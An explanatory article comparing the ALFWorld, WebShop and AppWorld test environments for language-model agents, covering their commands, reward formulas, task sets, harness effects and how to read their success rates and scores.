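# ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld: how three test environments for language-model agents differ, and what their scores show

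## What are ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, and how is an agent tested in them?

ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld are simulated worlds, or environments, in which researchers test language-model agents. An agent consists of a language model and the program that runs it, and it acts in an environment over several turns. On each turn, the model writes an action, the environment carries it out and returns a text, and the model uses that text to write its next action. ALFWorld (2020) simulates household chores, WebShop (2022) an online shop, and AppWorld (2024) a set of everyday apps that the agent operates by writing code. Each comes with tasks and an automatic check on whether the agent completed them, so researchers also use all three as benchmarks.

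### One task from instruction to score

*SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training agents, includes several excerpts from ALFWorld runs. In one, the agent starts in the middle of a kitchen. The opening text lists what is in the room, including fifteen cabinets, four countertops, a fridge and a microwave, and instructs the agent to heat a cup and put it in a cabinet. The text doesn't give the location of a cup, so the agent has to search. It writes the command "go to countertop 1", and the environment returns a sentence listing a butter knife, a roll of paper towels and a tomato. The agent then tries "go to stoveburner 1". An excerpt from late in a successful run shows how such a task ends. The agent writes "heat cup 2 with microwave 1", then "go to cabinet 1" and, because the cabinet is closed, "open cabinet 1". It then only has to put the cup inside.

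In *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), the environment gives the agent 10 for success or 0 for failure once it has completed the task or used up its steps. Until then, the only signal of whether a step was good is a deduction of 0.1 for an invalid action.

The state is the full condition of the environment at one moment. ALFWorld's engine stores it as a set of facts. In a small example from *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), the player is at the microwave, a mug is in the microwave, the microwave is closed, and the microwave can be opened. The command to open it replaces "closed" with "open" and leaves the other facts unchanged. The observation is the text that the environment returns after an action. An agent that walks up to this microwave reads only that it is closed, and the observation doesn't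 mention the mug, even though the mug is part of the state. Researchers call this partial observability. Because the agent must act without seeing the whole state, it has to search and keep track of what it has already found.

The action space is the set of all actions an agent can take. A run is one attempt at a task from start to end. Papers also call this an "episode", "rollout" or "trajectory".

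*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) models the agent's interaction with its environment as a partially observable Markov decision process (S, A, T, R, U, O). S is the set of states, A the action space, U the set of instructions and O the set of observations. The transition function T maps a state and an action to the next state, and R assigns the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent never sees the state itself, so *AgentGym* (Xi, Ding and colleagues, 2025) has it draw each action from a probability distribution, called the policy, that depends on the instruction and the history of earlier actions and observations.

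The harness, the program and prompt that connect a model to an environment, determines how much of that history the model reads. The ALFWorld prompt of Wang and colleagues contains the task, the number of steps taken so far, the most recent observations and actions, the current observation, and a list of admissible actions, which are those valid in the current state. The model has to reason first and then pick one action from the list. The harness also sets the step limit, which varies between papers. Wang and colleagues allow 15 steps in WebShop and 30 in AppWorld, while *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows 30 and 50. Both allow 50 in ALFWorld.

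Such choices can change a score a lot. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) compares results on 2,133 ALFWorld tasks using the same model and changing only the written instructions in the harness. Without instructions for each family of tasks, the agent completed 902 tasks, or 42%. With them, it completed 603 tasks that it had failed before and failed 93 that it had completed, a net gain of 24 percentage points. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and two papers that name the same model may have tested rather different agents.

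Results are usually summarized as a success rate, the share of tasks or runs that fully meet the benchmark's success criteria. Counting by task can give a different figure from counting by run. Ma and colleagues ran each agent ten times on each of 134 ALFWorld tasks, and the agent built on the model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 80.5% of those 1,340 runs. In another part of their analysis, they counted a task as successful if at least half of its ten runs succeeded. An agent that succeeds in six of ten runs on every task would score 60% by run but 100% by task under that rule.

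### The three environments

Shridhar and colleagues built ALFWorld from two older systems: ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated robot does chores using camera images, and TextWorld, an engine for text games. They made a matching text game for each ALFRED scene, so that an agent could learn a chore in text, such as cleaning a knife or heating a mug, and then do it as a simulated robot. Later papers on language-model agents, including one by Ma and colleagues, use ALFWorld as a text environment.

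Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) at Princeton University built WebShop, a simulated shop with a search engine, product pages and about 1.18 million real products collected from amazon.com. The agent receives a shopper's request, written by a crowd worker, and has to find and buy a product that fits it. The makers wanted the untidy language of the real web without needing a person to judge every purchase, so a program computes the reward by comparing the purchased product with the request.

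Harsh Trivedi and eight colleagues published AppWorld in 2024. The *AppWorld* page in Steel.dev's benchmark directory credits it to the natural-language-processing group at Stony Brook. AppWorld simulates nine apps, which *ProST* (2025) describes as abstract versions of Amazon, Spotify, Venmo, Gmail and others, filled with the data of around 100 invented people. A typical request concerns a user's messages, payments or playlists. *Position* (2026) points out that an agent can send money or delete mail without real consequences because the apps are copies. Using simulated apps also lets every run of a task start from the same data.

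### Testing a model as it is, and training it first

Researchers use these benchmarks in two ways, and the resulting scores measure different things. The first is to write a prompt, run the model on the test tasks and count its successes, without changing the model's parameters (the numbers set by its training). *ReAct* (2022) is an early example on ALFWorld and WebShop. Its prompts had the model write out its reasoning between actions. The best ReAct trial reached an average success rate of 71% on ALFWorld, against 45% for the best trial with actions alone. The weakest ReAct trial reached 48%, so the gap between ReAct trials was nearly as large as the gap between the best trials with and without reasoning.

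The second way is to train the model inside the environment by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to reward more likely, and then to test it on held-out tasks, tasks that it did not train on. ALFWorld, for instance, has 3,553 training tasks and two separate test sets, one of them in rooms that are new to the agent. A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, eight in the experiments of both Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, and each run i receives a reward R_i. The method then computes an advantage, a number that says how much better the run did than a baseline, here the group's average:

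A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of the eight runs succeed with reward 1 and six fail with reward 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful run gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failed run about −0.6. Training then makes the actions in the successful runs more likely and those in the failed runs less likely. If all eight runs fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no training signal.

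Shridhar and colleagues, who made ALFWorld, tried reinforcement learning in 2020 with a text agent that had to compose each command piece by piece. They estimated the chance of randomly producing a valid ten-piece command at about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so they trained the agent to imitate a rule-based expert instead. A present-day language model has a much better starting point because it can already write plausible commands and occasionally complete a task. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B succeeded on 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks when only prompted and 81.8% after training with GRPO.

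With training, the larger Qwen2.5-7B went from 14.8% to 72.5% on ALFWorld and from 7.8% to 72.4% on WebShop. In the same table, GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, scored 48.0% and 23.7%. The small trained models had practised this kind of task in the same environment with the same commands, while GPT-4o had only a prompt, so the scores don't show that the small models are more capable in general. The figures also may not be directly comparable, because Li and colleagues took the prompting figures from an earlier paper and produced the training figures themselves. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) also takes its baseline results from earlier papers, so a single table can mix results from different harnesses.

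AppWorld is now also used for training, though with fewer tasks: 105, according to *ProST*. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) notes that with so few tasks, training must repeat them many times. Its training still raised the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model by more than 50 percentage points.

### In what sense the tasks test tool use

AppWorld directly tests tool use, which in work on language models usually means calling another program's functions. Its apps have 457 such functions, known as application programming interfaces (APIs), and the agent writes Python code that calls them. The output of one call is often the input to the next. In an example from Li and colleagues, GPT-4o took 18 steps, starting with the login, to like all of today's Venmo payments involving the user's roommates.

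ALFWorld's microwaves and sinks are tools in the everyday sense, but the agent operates them through a short list of fixed commands. In WebShop, the agent clicks buttons and composes only the search query freely. Researchers distinguish both from tool use. Xi and colleagues classify ALFWorld under household tasks and WebShop under web navigation, and reserve "tool use" for other environments with functions for weather, films or to-do lists. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) uses all three benchmarks but describes only AppWorld as application-level tool use.

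In *SkillForge*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with the same method for each benchmark. It succeeded on 93.6% of tasks in ALFWorld and 83.0% in WebShop, but only 23.8% in AppWorld. A high score for searching rooms or web pages therefore seems to be weak evidence that an agent can program against an unfamiliar set of APIs.

### Three benchmarks in one paper

Researchers were testing agents across several environments before AppWorld existed. In 2023, Liu et al. included ALFWorld and WebShop in AgentBench, a suite of eight environments that also had a computer's command line and a database, and tested 25 language models in it. Papers from 2025 and 2026 began to report ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld together. Li et al., Wang et al. and Yang et al. use the three to compare training methods, and Ma et al. use them to study how consistently an untrained agent behaves from run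 to run. Including AppWorld is useful because it would reveal a method's dependence on short, fixed commands, which its inventors might otherwise miss.

The table lists the success criteria that Ma and colleagues used. WebShop also gives partial credit for a purchase that meets some of the requirements, and papers report this credit separately as a score.

| | ALFWorld | WebShop | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
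| Setting | Rooms of a house | Online shop with real product data | Nine everyday apps with invented users |
| Form of action | Short command, such as "open cabinet 1" | Search query or click on a button | Python code that calls APIs |
| Form of observation | A sentence or two on the result | Text of the current web page | Output of the code |
| Test of success | The goal condition holds, such as a heated cup in a cabinet | The purchase earns the full reward of 1 | All of the task's automatic checks pass |

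## What does ALFWorld ask an agent to do?

An ALFWorld task is a household chore stated in one sentence, such as "heat some egg and put it in countertop". The agent has to find the object, often by opening drawers and cabinets, then heat, cool or clean it if the task requires it, and put it in the right place. The agent works entirely in text, but the rooms and chores come from the visual benchmark ALFRED, which explains much of what the text game includes and leaves out.

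### From a visual scene to a text game

ALFRED's 30 kitchens, 30 bedrooms, 30 bathrooms and 30 living rooms exist in a 3D simulator called THOR. Each room has fixed furniture and a changing set of portable objects. An agent in ALFRED acts in small steps, such as moving ahead, rotating left or looking down. It also gets step-by-step directions from crowd workers, for example to turn around and walk to the microwave. Shridhar and colleagues dropped these directions and kept only the goal, so an ALFWorld agent has to work out the steps itself. They also left out chores that involve slicing food or using a portable container such as a bowl.

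They then described each scene in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation for the facts that are true in a world and for the way each action changes them. The TextWorld engine builds a game from this description, and its planner keeps the list of facts up to date. In the engine's notation, the earlier example of a player at a closed microwave with a mug inside looks like this:

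at(player, microwave) ⊗ in(mug, microwave) ⊗ closed(microwave) ⊗ openable(microwave)

The sign ⊗ joins facts that hold at the same time. The command "open microwave" is valid in this state and changes it to:

at(player, microwave) ⊗ in(mug, microwave) ⊗ open(microwave) ⊗ openable(microwave)

A text generator then chooses a sentence template that suits the last action and the new state, and fills in the names. It has two templates for opening a container, one that lists the contents and one for when it is empty. After this command, the agent would read for the first time that there is a mug in the microwave.

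### The commands and what they return

The text game has nine commands that act on the world and a few that only return information. The table gives an example of each main command, using the templates that Shridhar and colleagues published.

| Command | Observation if the command works |
|---|---|
| go to countertop 1 | "You arrive at countertop 1", then the objects on it; for a closed container, only that it is closed |
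| take egg 1 from countertop 1 | "You pick up the egg 1 from the countertop 1" |
| put egg 1 in/on countertop 1 | "You put the egg 1 on the countertop 1" |
| open fridge 1 | "You open the fridge 1", then its contents |
| close fridge 1 | "You close the fridge 1" |
| toggle desklamp 1 | "You turn the desklamp 1 on" |
| clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1 | "You clean the mug 1 with the sinkbasin 1" |
| heat egg 1 with microwave 1 | "You heat the egg 1 with the microwave 1" |
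| cool potato 1 with fridge 1 | "You cool the potato 1 with the fridge 1" |
| inventory | What the agent is carrying |
| examine egg 1 | Whether the object is hot, cold or clean; for a place, the objects on it |

The wording of commands varies slightly between versions. Recent runs use "move egg 1 to countertop 1" instead of "put", and the makers' sample games use "use desklamp 1" instead of "toggle". Most observations are short. Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *STATE2STATE*, had a program take random valid actions in the text game and selected 4,256 of the resulting observations as training targets. Half were no longer than 44 characters, but the selection favoured commands that change something, most of which the game confirms in a single short sentence.

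If a command fails, the environment returns only "Nothing happens". The message is the same whether the agent misspelled an object's name, tried to take something that isn't there or gave a command that changes nothing, so the agent has to work out the reason itself. A harness can make this harder by leaving the failed command out of the prompt. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) includes the full prompt from one step of a task to clean a mug and put it in the coffee machine. The prompt shows the two most recent observations, each with the action that the agent took next. The older observation is "Nothing happens", but the command that caused it came one step earlier, so the prompt no longer includes it.

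A command that works in ALFWorld always has the same effect when given in the same state. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (Jang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes each action as triggering a deterministic change of state.

### Six types of task

Each task is one of six types. The table shows how many of each type Shridhar and colleagues put in the training set and the two test sets.

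| Type | What the agent must do | Training | Test, seen rooms | Test, unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Put an object in a given place | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Examine in light | Hold an object and turn on a lamp | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| Clean and place | Wash an object, then put it in a given place | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat and place | Heat an object in the microwave, then put it in a given place | 459 | 16 | 23 |
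| Cool and place | Cool an object in the fridge, then put it in a given place | 533 | 25 | 21 |
| Pick two and place | Put two objects of the same kind in one place | 813 | 24 | 17 |
| All | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

The 140 tasks in seen rooms reuse combinations of chore, object, place and room from training, but the positions and number of objects differ. The 134 tasks in unseen rooms have new layouts and furniture, though the pairing of object and place may have appeared in training. An agent can't pass either set by memorising where things are.

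The test sets are small, so one task in the unseen set changes the overall score by about 0.75 percentage points, and one "pick two and place" task changes the score for its type by almost 6 points. A gap of two or three points between agents on one pass through the unseen set is therefore a difference of three or four tasks.

The instructions read oddly because they come from templates. Each task type has two templates, which produce instructions such as "put a hot egg in countertop" and "heat some egg and put it in countertop", and the generator is equally likely to pick either. The instruction names a kind of object and a kind of place, so any egg and any countertop will do.

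The text game's reward is all-or-nothing, but ALFRED also measures partial success. For "put a hot potato on the countertop", it counts three conditions: something is hot, a potato is on the countertop, and a hot potato is on the countertop. An agent that delivers a cold potato gets a third of the credit in ALFRED but nothing in the text game.

### A complete run

An appendix to *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* contains a complete run of the egg task by Qwen2.5-7B after training. The opening text lists 36 places in the kitchen, including nine cabinets, thirteen drawers, six stove burners and two countertops, but it doesn't list any portable objects.

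The agent reasons that eggs are usually in the fridge and goes there first. The fridge is closed, so the agent opens it and finds a bowl, a pan, a plate and a potato. It moves on to countertop 1, which holds fourteen things but no egg, and then to countertop 2, which has three eggs. The fifth action is "take egg 1 from countertop 2". The agent then goes to the microwave, opens it and finds it empty. It writes "heat egg 1 with microwave 1", and the environment confirms this in one sentence. The ninth action takes the agent back to countertop 1, and the tenth is "move egg 1 to countertop 1". This meets the goal of putting a heated egg on a countertop, using ten of the fifty steps the harness allows.

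An agent that knew where the egg was could have finished in six actions: go to the egg, take it, go to the microwave, heat it, go to a countertop and put it down. The agent in this run took four more, three of them to search. The rule-based expert that Shridhar and colleagues wrote for training splits a heating task into roughly the same six subgoals.

The fourth was opening the microwave, which the game doesn't require. The agent only has to stand at the microwave with the object and give the command "heat". The prompt in *StateFlow* (2024), another paper that uses ALFWorld, tells the agent that it need not open the microwave or put the object inside. In a real kitchen, the same step would involve opening the door, placing the egg inside, closing the door, starting the microwave, waiting and taking the egg out.

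Just before heating the egg, the model wrongly wrote that the egg was on countertop 2, although it had picked it up three actions earlier. It still chose the correct command, noting that "heat egg 1 with microwave 1" was available. The list of admissible actions probably helped. This run counts the same toward the success rate as one in which the agent kept track of the egg throughout.

### BUTLER and the transfer to the visual simulator

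In 2020, Shridhar and colleagues used an agent called BUTLER to test transfer from the text game to the 3D simulator. BUTLER predates agents built on today's large language models, so its scores are now of historical interest. The experiments still matter because they compare the text game directly with the visual version.

BUTLER has three parts. The text agent, a fairly small neural network, reads the goal and the observations and writes a command word by word. In the visual simulator, an image detector finds the objects in view and puts their names into the same kind of sentence the text game uses, so the text agent can work as before. A controller then translates each command into physical actions. For "go to microwave 1", it finds the microwave on a room map it has from the start, plans the shortest path and carries out the moves.

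The text agent learned from the rule-based expert through a method called DAgger. The expert chooses the actions at first and gradually hands over to the agent. Throughout, the expert supplies the correct command for each situation, and the agent learns to imitate it. The agent thus gets corrections for situations that its own mistakes lead to, which recorded demonstrations don't cover. Trained this way on all six task types together, BUTLER completed 40% of the text tasks in seen rooms and 37% in unseen rooms, while the same network trained on recorded demonstrations completed 10% and 9%.

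Part of BUTLER's advantage came from how it handled the response "Nothing happens". When it always wrote its single most likely command, it tended to repeat a failed command indefinitely, because nothing in the observation led it to choose a different one. The researchers therefore let it try up to five alternative wordings after a failure. Without this, its scores fell to 19% and 22%.

The researchers then put BUTLER in the visual simulator without further training. They also tested a version with perfect perception and navigation, which received the true list of objects in view and jumped straight to its destination.

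| BUTLER, trained in text on all six types | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Text game | 40% | 37% |
| Visual simulator, with perfect perception and navigation | 37% | 26% |
| Visual simulator, with its own detector and controller | 19% | 10% |
| The same, with goals in people's own words | 8% | 3% |

In unseen rooms, BUTLER scored 11 points lower in the visual simulator than in the text game, even with perfect perception and navigation. It lost another 16 points when it had to use its own detector and controller. (The paper's transfer experiment, which selects among the training runs differently, gives 35% instead of 37% for the text game, which would make the first drop 9 points.) Seeing and moving therefore account for more of the total drop than the remaining physical differences do.

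How much perception and navigation contribute to the drop in success from text to simulator depends on the chore. The researchers also trained a separate agent for each type of chore. In unseen rooms, the cooling agent completed 91% of its tasks in text, 27% in the simulator with perfect perception and navigation, and 19% without them, so most of its drop had other causes. The heating agent went from 83% to 60% to 16%, with most of the drop coming from perception and navigation.

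The last row of the table concerns the goals in ALFRED that people wrote, which contain 66 verbs and 189 nouns that the templates never use, such as "chill" and "rag". BUTLER had learned only from templates and completed few of these tasks. Present-day language models already know such words, so the poor result probably reflects the agents of that time more than the environment.

### Training in text or in the simulator

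Shridhar and colleagues compared agents trained only in text, only in the visual simulator, and on a mixture of 75% text and 25% visual training. Each agent trained for 50,000 runs and then took the visual tests with perfect perception and navigation supplied.

In unseen rooms, the agent trained only in text completed 34.3% of the tasks, while the agent trained in the simulator and the one trained on a mixture of the two each completed 23.1%. In seen rooms, the agent trained in the simulator did better than the one trained in text, completing 33.6% against 27.1%. The researchers concluded that the agent trained in the simulator had overfitted to its training rooms. They suggest that an agent training in text can focus on learning the task because it doesn't have to deal with physical failures, either its own or those of the expert it imitates.

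Training in text was also about seven times faster than training in the simulator, at 6.1 runs per second against 0.9, because it needs no image rendering or physics. At those speeds, 50,000 runs take a little over two hours in text and more than fifteen in the simulator.

The result in unseen rooms supports the idea behind ALFWorld, but it comes from only 134 tasks. The two percentages correspond to 46 and 31 completed tasks, and each is the best score the agent reached at any point in training. The comparison shows that an agent can learn the order of steps in text and use it in a 3D scene. Every agent was given perfect perception and navigation, so the comparison doesn't show that text training prepares an agent to see or move.

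### What the text version leaves out

The text game does not model the size of objects. In an example from Shridhar and colleagues, TextWorld may let the agent put a large pot in a microwave, but in the simulator the pot may not fit.

The text game also requires no visual perception. It gives every object a correct name and a number, so an agent at countertop 2 reads that there are three eggs and can refer to each of them. BUTLER's image detector had to find those objects in a picture and sometimes got them wrong. In the text game, the agent can go to a location with one command and always arrives, whereas BUTLER's controller could collide with furniture even though it had a map.

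Grasping can't fail for physical reasons either. If the object is there and the agent may take it, "take egg 1" always works, so the agent never has to check for a failed grasp. In the physical simulator, even the expert programs sometimes failed because an action was impossible or the physics behaved unpredictably. The simulator also simplifies grasping, since BUTLER picks up an object by marking its pixels in the image, not by controlling fingers.

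Today's agents do far better in the text game than BUTLER did. For instance, Lei and colleagues' best 8-billion-parameter agent completed 97.8% of the tasks in unseen rooms. Such a score is good evidence that an agent can search a room sensibly, and order and carry out the steps of a simple chore, when it has accurate descriptions and commands that work. A household robot also has to produce those descriptions from camera images and turn the commands into movements.

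Another reason for caution is that the text version supplies a list of admissible actions and the visual version doesn't, according to the code notes by Shridhar and colleagues. When the researchers trained their early agents to choose from a list, the agents completed no tasks after transfer to the simulator. Today's agents may not fail this way, because language models have general knowledge that those small networks lacked, but a score obtained with the list doesn't show whether they would succeed in the simulator.

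Jang and colleagues tested planning methods both in ALFWorld and on a real robot arm. On the robot, a depth camera and a vision-language model describe the scene, the planner chooses a skill such as "pick" or "pour", and other software checks for collisions and works out the arm's joint positions. The planner therefore does a job close to that of an ALFWorld agent. Their own method did best both in ALFWorld and on the robot, but two older methods, SayCanPay and FLARE, ranked differently in the two tests. In familiar types of ALFWorld tasks and rooms, SayCanPay succeeded on 51% of tasks and FLARE on 21%. On the robot, they were about level in familiar settings, at 53% and 57%, but in new settings SayCanPay fell to 8% and FLARE to 36%. The reversal may have several causes, because the robot tests covered only 29 task set-ups and both methods used a larger language model there than in ALFWorld.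 It is still a reason not to choose a robot's planner by its ALFWorld score alone, and that score does not estimate how often the robot would finish the chore.

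## What does WebShop ask an agent to do?

A WebShop task is a shopper's request of one or two sentences, such as a request for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent searches the shop, opens products, selects a colour or size where the page offers one, and clicks "Buy", which ends the run. The product pages contain whatever sellers wrote on Amazon, rather than fixed names like ALFWorld's "egg", so much of the agent's work is deciding whether a product fits the request.

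### The products and the requests

Yao and colleagues collected 1,181,436 products in five categories: fashion, beauty, electronics, furniture and food. A product's text averages 263 words. Some products have options, such as a size, a colour or a pack of two, and the catalogue contains 842,849 different options.

The researchers showed crowd workers a product's title, category, options and attributes, and had them write a request that would lead a shopping assistant to that product. An attribute is a short phrase that describes the product, such as "waterproof" or "soft sole". Each request had to include at least one attribute and one option, in natural language and without copying the title. The request for sneakers, for instance, uses "puffy soles" for "soft sole". Each request has a price limit somewhat above the product's price. The 12,087 requests average 16 words, and 500 of them form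 the test set.

The shop varies between papers. The code from Yao and colleagues loads only 1,000 products by default. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) uses the first 100,000 products and the 1,021 human-written instructions for them. Prices can differ too, because the original code draws prices and price limits at random each time it starts. *Repairs for Whom?* holds the random draw constant, while *ExpeL* (2023) replaces it with the average value.

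### Pages and actions

The shop has four types of page: a search page, a results page, an item page for each product, and item-detail pages with further information such as the full description. The table lists the actions and the page each one leads to.

| Current page | Action | Next page |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Enter a search query as free text | Results |
| Results | Click a product | Item |
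| Results | Click "Next" or "Prev" | Another page of results |
| Item | Select an option | The same item page |
| Item | Click "Description" or "Overview" | Item-detail |
| Item | Click "Prev" | Results |
| Item-detail | Click "Prev" | Item |
| Results, item or item-detail | Click "Back to search" | Search |
| Item | Click "Buy" | None; the run ends |

In the set-up of *Repairs for Whom?*, an action that isn't available on the current page does nothing but still uses up a step.

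The search engine ranks products with BM25, a standard formula that scores each product by the query words in its text, giving rare words more weight, without interpreting their meaning. The same query always returns the same 50 products, ten to a page. When Yao and colleagues used the whole instruction as the query, the product the instruction was based on appeared on the first page nearly a third of the time, but was missing from the 50 results more than half the time. It is probably easier to find in a smaller catalogue, where fewer similar products can rank above it.

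Each page comes in two formats. The HTML format is an ordinary web page with pictures, which the human participants used in a browser. The simple format contains only the page's text and buttons, and the researchers trained and tested all their models on it.

### One purchase from search to "Buy"

One request in the test by Yao and colleagues was for white blackout shades, 66 inches wide, 66 inches high and easy to install. A human shopper first searched for white shades with the measurements written out in words, opened one product, rejected it and went back to the search page. The shopper then searched for "66 x 66 blackout shades", which suits the search engine better because sellers tend to abbreviate inches, width and height. The shopper opened a product from the new results, selected the 66-by-66 size and a white blackout version, and clicked "Buy". These eight actions earned the full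 reward of 1.

An agent that the researchers had trained received the same request and took only three actions. It searched for shades 65 inches wide, opened a product and bought it without selecting any options, which earned it a reward of 0.2.

### How the reward works

A program computes the reward at the moment of purchase:

r = r_type × (|U_att ∩ Y_att| + |U_opt ∩ Y_opt| + 1[y_price ≤ u_price]) / (|U_att| + |U_opt| + 1)

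U_att and U_opt are the sets of attributes and options the user asked for, and Y_att and Y_opt are those of the agent's purchase. The sign ∩ gives the members that two sets share, and vertical bars count the members of a set. The term 1[y_price ≤ u_price] is 1 if the product's price y_price is within the limit u_price, and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the share of requirements that the purchase meets, counting the price limit as one requirement.

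The request for sneakers has two required attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option ("black and blue") and a price limit, so the denominator is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. If the agent buys waterproof sneakers in the right colour for 80 dollars, but without a soft sole, the fraction is (1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 3/4.

The factor r_type reduces the reward if the purchase is the wrong type of product. Butter and plant-based meat can both be free of genetically modified ingredients and come in packs of two, so the fraction alone might not distinguish them. In Liu and colleagues' version, r_type depends on the overlap between the nouns in the purchased product's title and those in the target product's title. It is 0 if there is no overlap and 0.1 if the overlap is below 0.1. It is 0.5 if the overlap is at most 0.2 and the products match neither in category nor in the query used to collect them from Amazon.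 Otherwise it is 1, as it is for the sneakers, whose reward stays at 3/4. Yao and colleagues' appendix reverses the condition for 0.5, which would penalise good matches. This looks like a misprint, because *ShopSimulator* (2026), a paper on a similar shop in Chinese, gives the same condition as Liu and colleagues when it describes WebShop's code.

The score that papers report for WebShop is the average reward multiplied by 100, while the success rate is the percentage of runs with a reward of exactly 1. Buying the sneakers without a soft sole earns a reward of 0.75 but counts as a failure. An agent that earned 0.75 on every task would have a score of 75 and a success rate of 0%. An agent that bought a product that met every requirement on half the tasks, and nothing on the rest, would have a score of 50 and a success rate of 50%.

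Failed purchases can earn a lot of partial credit. In a run from *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), the request was for a purple men's shirt in size x-small. The agent chose a shirt that wasn't available in that colour or size and still received 0.727. The score is still useful when successes are rare. In a trial for *Repairs for Whom?*, only 7% of runs earned the full reward, so the researchers made the average reward their main measure.

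Partial credit may also affect what an agent learns. *ShopSimulator* compares two rewards for training the same 8-billion-parameter model, a loose one and a strict one that a low score on a single component can pull down. When the agent received the full request at the start, the model trained on the strict reward succeeded on 30.2% of tasks, compared with 28.1% for the loose one. The difference was 5.4 percentage points when the agent also had a profile of the shopper, but in one of the four settings the success rates were almost the same.

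### Where the hidden attributes come from

The agent never sees the list of attributes that the program checks. Yao and colleagues built this list from the product texts. For each category, they scored pairs of neighbouring words by TF-IDF, which favours phrases that are frequent in one text and rare in others. They then read each category's 200 highest-scoring pairs and kept those that described something specific about a product. For example, they kept "dry skin", because a cream can be good for dry skin, and dropped "hair color" as too vague and "oz ml" as meaningless. This left 670 attributes, and a product has about three on average.

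Because the reward compares attributes, options, price and type, the agent doesn't have to find the exact product that the crowd worker saw. In an experiment in the same paper, a program with access to the hidden labels tried every product in the search results with every combination of options, then bought the best one. With the plain instruction as its query, the program got the full reward on 85.4% of the test tasks, although such a query misses the original product more than half the time. So in at least a third of the tasks, a different product seems to have met every requirement.

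A sensible purchase can also lose points because the program compares words rather than meanings. According to *ShopSimulator*, WebShop's code allows small differences in spelling and looks for a missing attribute in the product's title and description, but it doesn't recognise synonyms. If the request requires "lightweight" and the page uses "easy carry", the purchase gets no credit for that attribute.

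Yao and colleagues measured the effect by re-scoring 200 human purchases by hand, without looking at the automatic rewards. They gave credit for synonyms but not for avoidable mistakes, such as choosing blue when cyan was available. For 100 purchases by average workers, the score rose from 74.9 to 76.3. For 100 purchases by the best workers, whom they call experts, it rose from 81.5 to 89.9. The automatic reward was never higher than the manual one. It underrated the experts' purchases by more, so the gap between the two groups was 6.6 points with automatic scoring and 13.6 with manual scoring.

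Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *LASER*, built a shopping agent on GPT-4 and examined 30 of its failed runs. They judged that the purchase met the request in 9 of them, including one where the agent bought a green table lamp for a living room, within budget, and scored 0.666. In another 12, the agent wrote a suitable query but the search engine returned no product that fitted. The agent overlooked a detail in only the remaining 9, for instance by buying shoes in the right colour and size that weren't high-heeled.

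The agent succeeded on 50% of the test tasks. If the same shares held there, about 15% of all tasks would be acceptable purchases that the program counted as failures. This estimate is rough because 30 runs is a small sample and the researchers were judging their own agent. It agrees with the manual re-scoring, though, and both suggest that a 100% success rate isn't a realistic target for a competent shopper.

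### The first results and the human score

The simplest agent that Yao and colleagues tested in 2022 always searched for the exact instruction and bought the first result without selecting any options. It scored 45.6 and succeeded on 9.6% of the tasks. They also trained two small language models on 1,012 recorded human runs, one to write queries and one to choose clicks. Together, the two models scored 59.9 and succeeded on 29.1% of the tasks.

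Further training by reinforcement learning raised the average score to 62.4, the highest of the paper's models, but slightly lowered the success rate, to 28.7%. The agent learned to buy sooner, so its runs were about half as long, and its purchases matched more attributes but fewer options. Because the reward gives partial credit, the average score could rise even though fewer purchases were perfect.

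Human experts scored 82.1 and succeeded on 59.6% of the tasks. That success rate is low for an everyday activity, which Yao and colleagues attribute mainly to the workers' limited patience and consistency. The experts were the best seven of thirteen workers who had passed a qualification test, and five of them took part in the evaluation. When three other workers are included, the human success rate was 50.0%. The best worker reached 69.5% and the weakest 10%. Workers typically failed by searching once, opening a product with a promising title and buying it even though it lacked the required option. They were paid 70 cents per run, so they had little reason to keep looking. Strict word matching lowered their scores further.

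The 59.6% is therefore what a few paid workers achieved under this scoring program, and a careful person could do better. Trained agents, including Yang and colleagues' agent, have since passed this figure after learning what the program rewards by training in the shop.

In 2022, agents fell furthest behind the experts in selecting options, and newer agents still get details wrong. *SkillPyramid* (2026) describes agents that search, browse and buy in the right order but choose the wrong size, colour or quantity. Its method extracts general procedures from past runs, which helps less in WebShop than in ALFWorld because the procedure is short and success depends on the particular product. In *HarnessX* (2026), which improves an agent's harness step by step, many early failures occurred because the agent got stuck rewording its query or paging through results. Once these loops became rarer,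 most of the remaining errors were in choosing a product and checking its attributes.

### The test on amazon.com and ebay.com

Yao and colleagues also tried their agents on two real shopping sites, using 100 of the test instructions and no further training. A program converted each live page into the simple format and translated the agent's choice back into a web address. The program did not send option clicks or the final "Buy" to the site, so the agent never placed an order. The researchers then scored the chosen products by hand with the same formula. Each table cell shows the score and then the success rate.

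| | WebShop | amazon.com | ebay.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 45.6 / 9.6% | 45.8 / 19% | 31.7 / 7% |
| Imitation | 59.9 / 29.1% | 61.5 / 27% | 58.2 / 21% |
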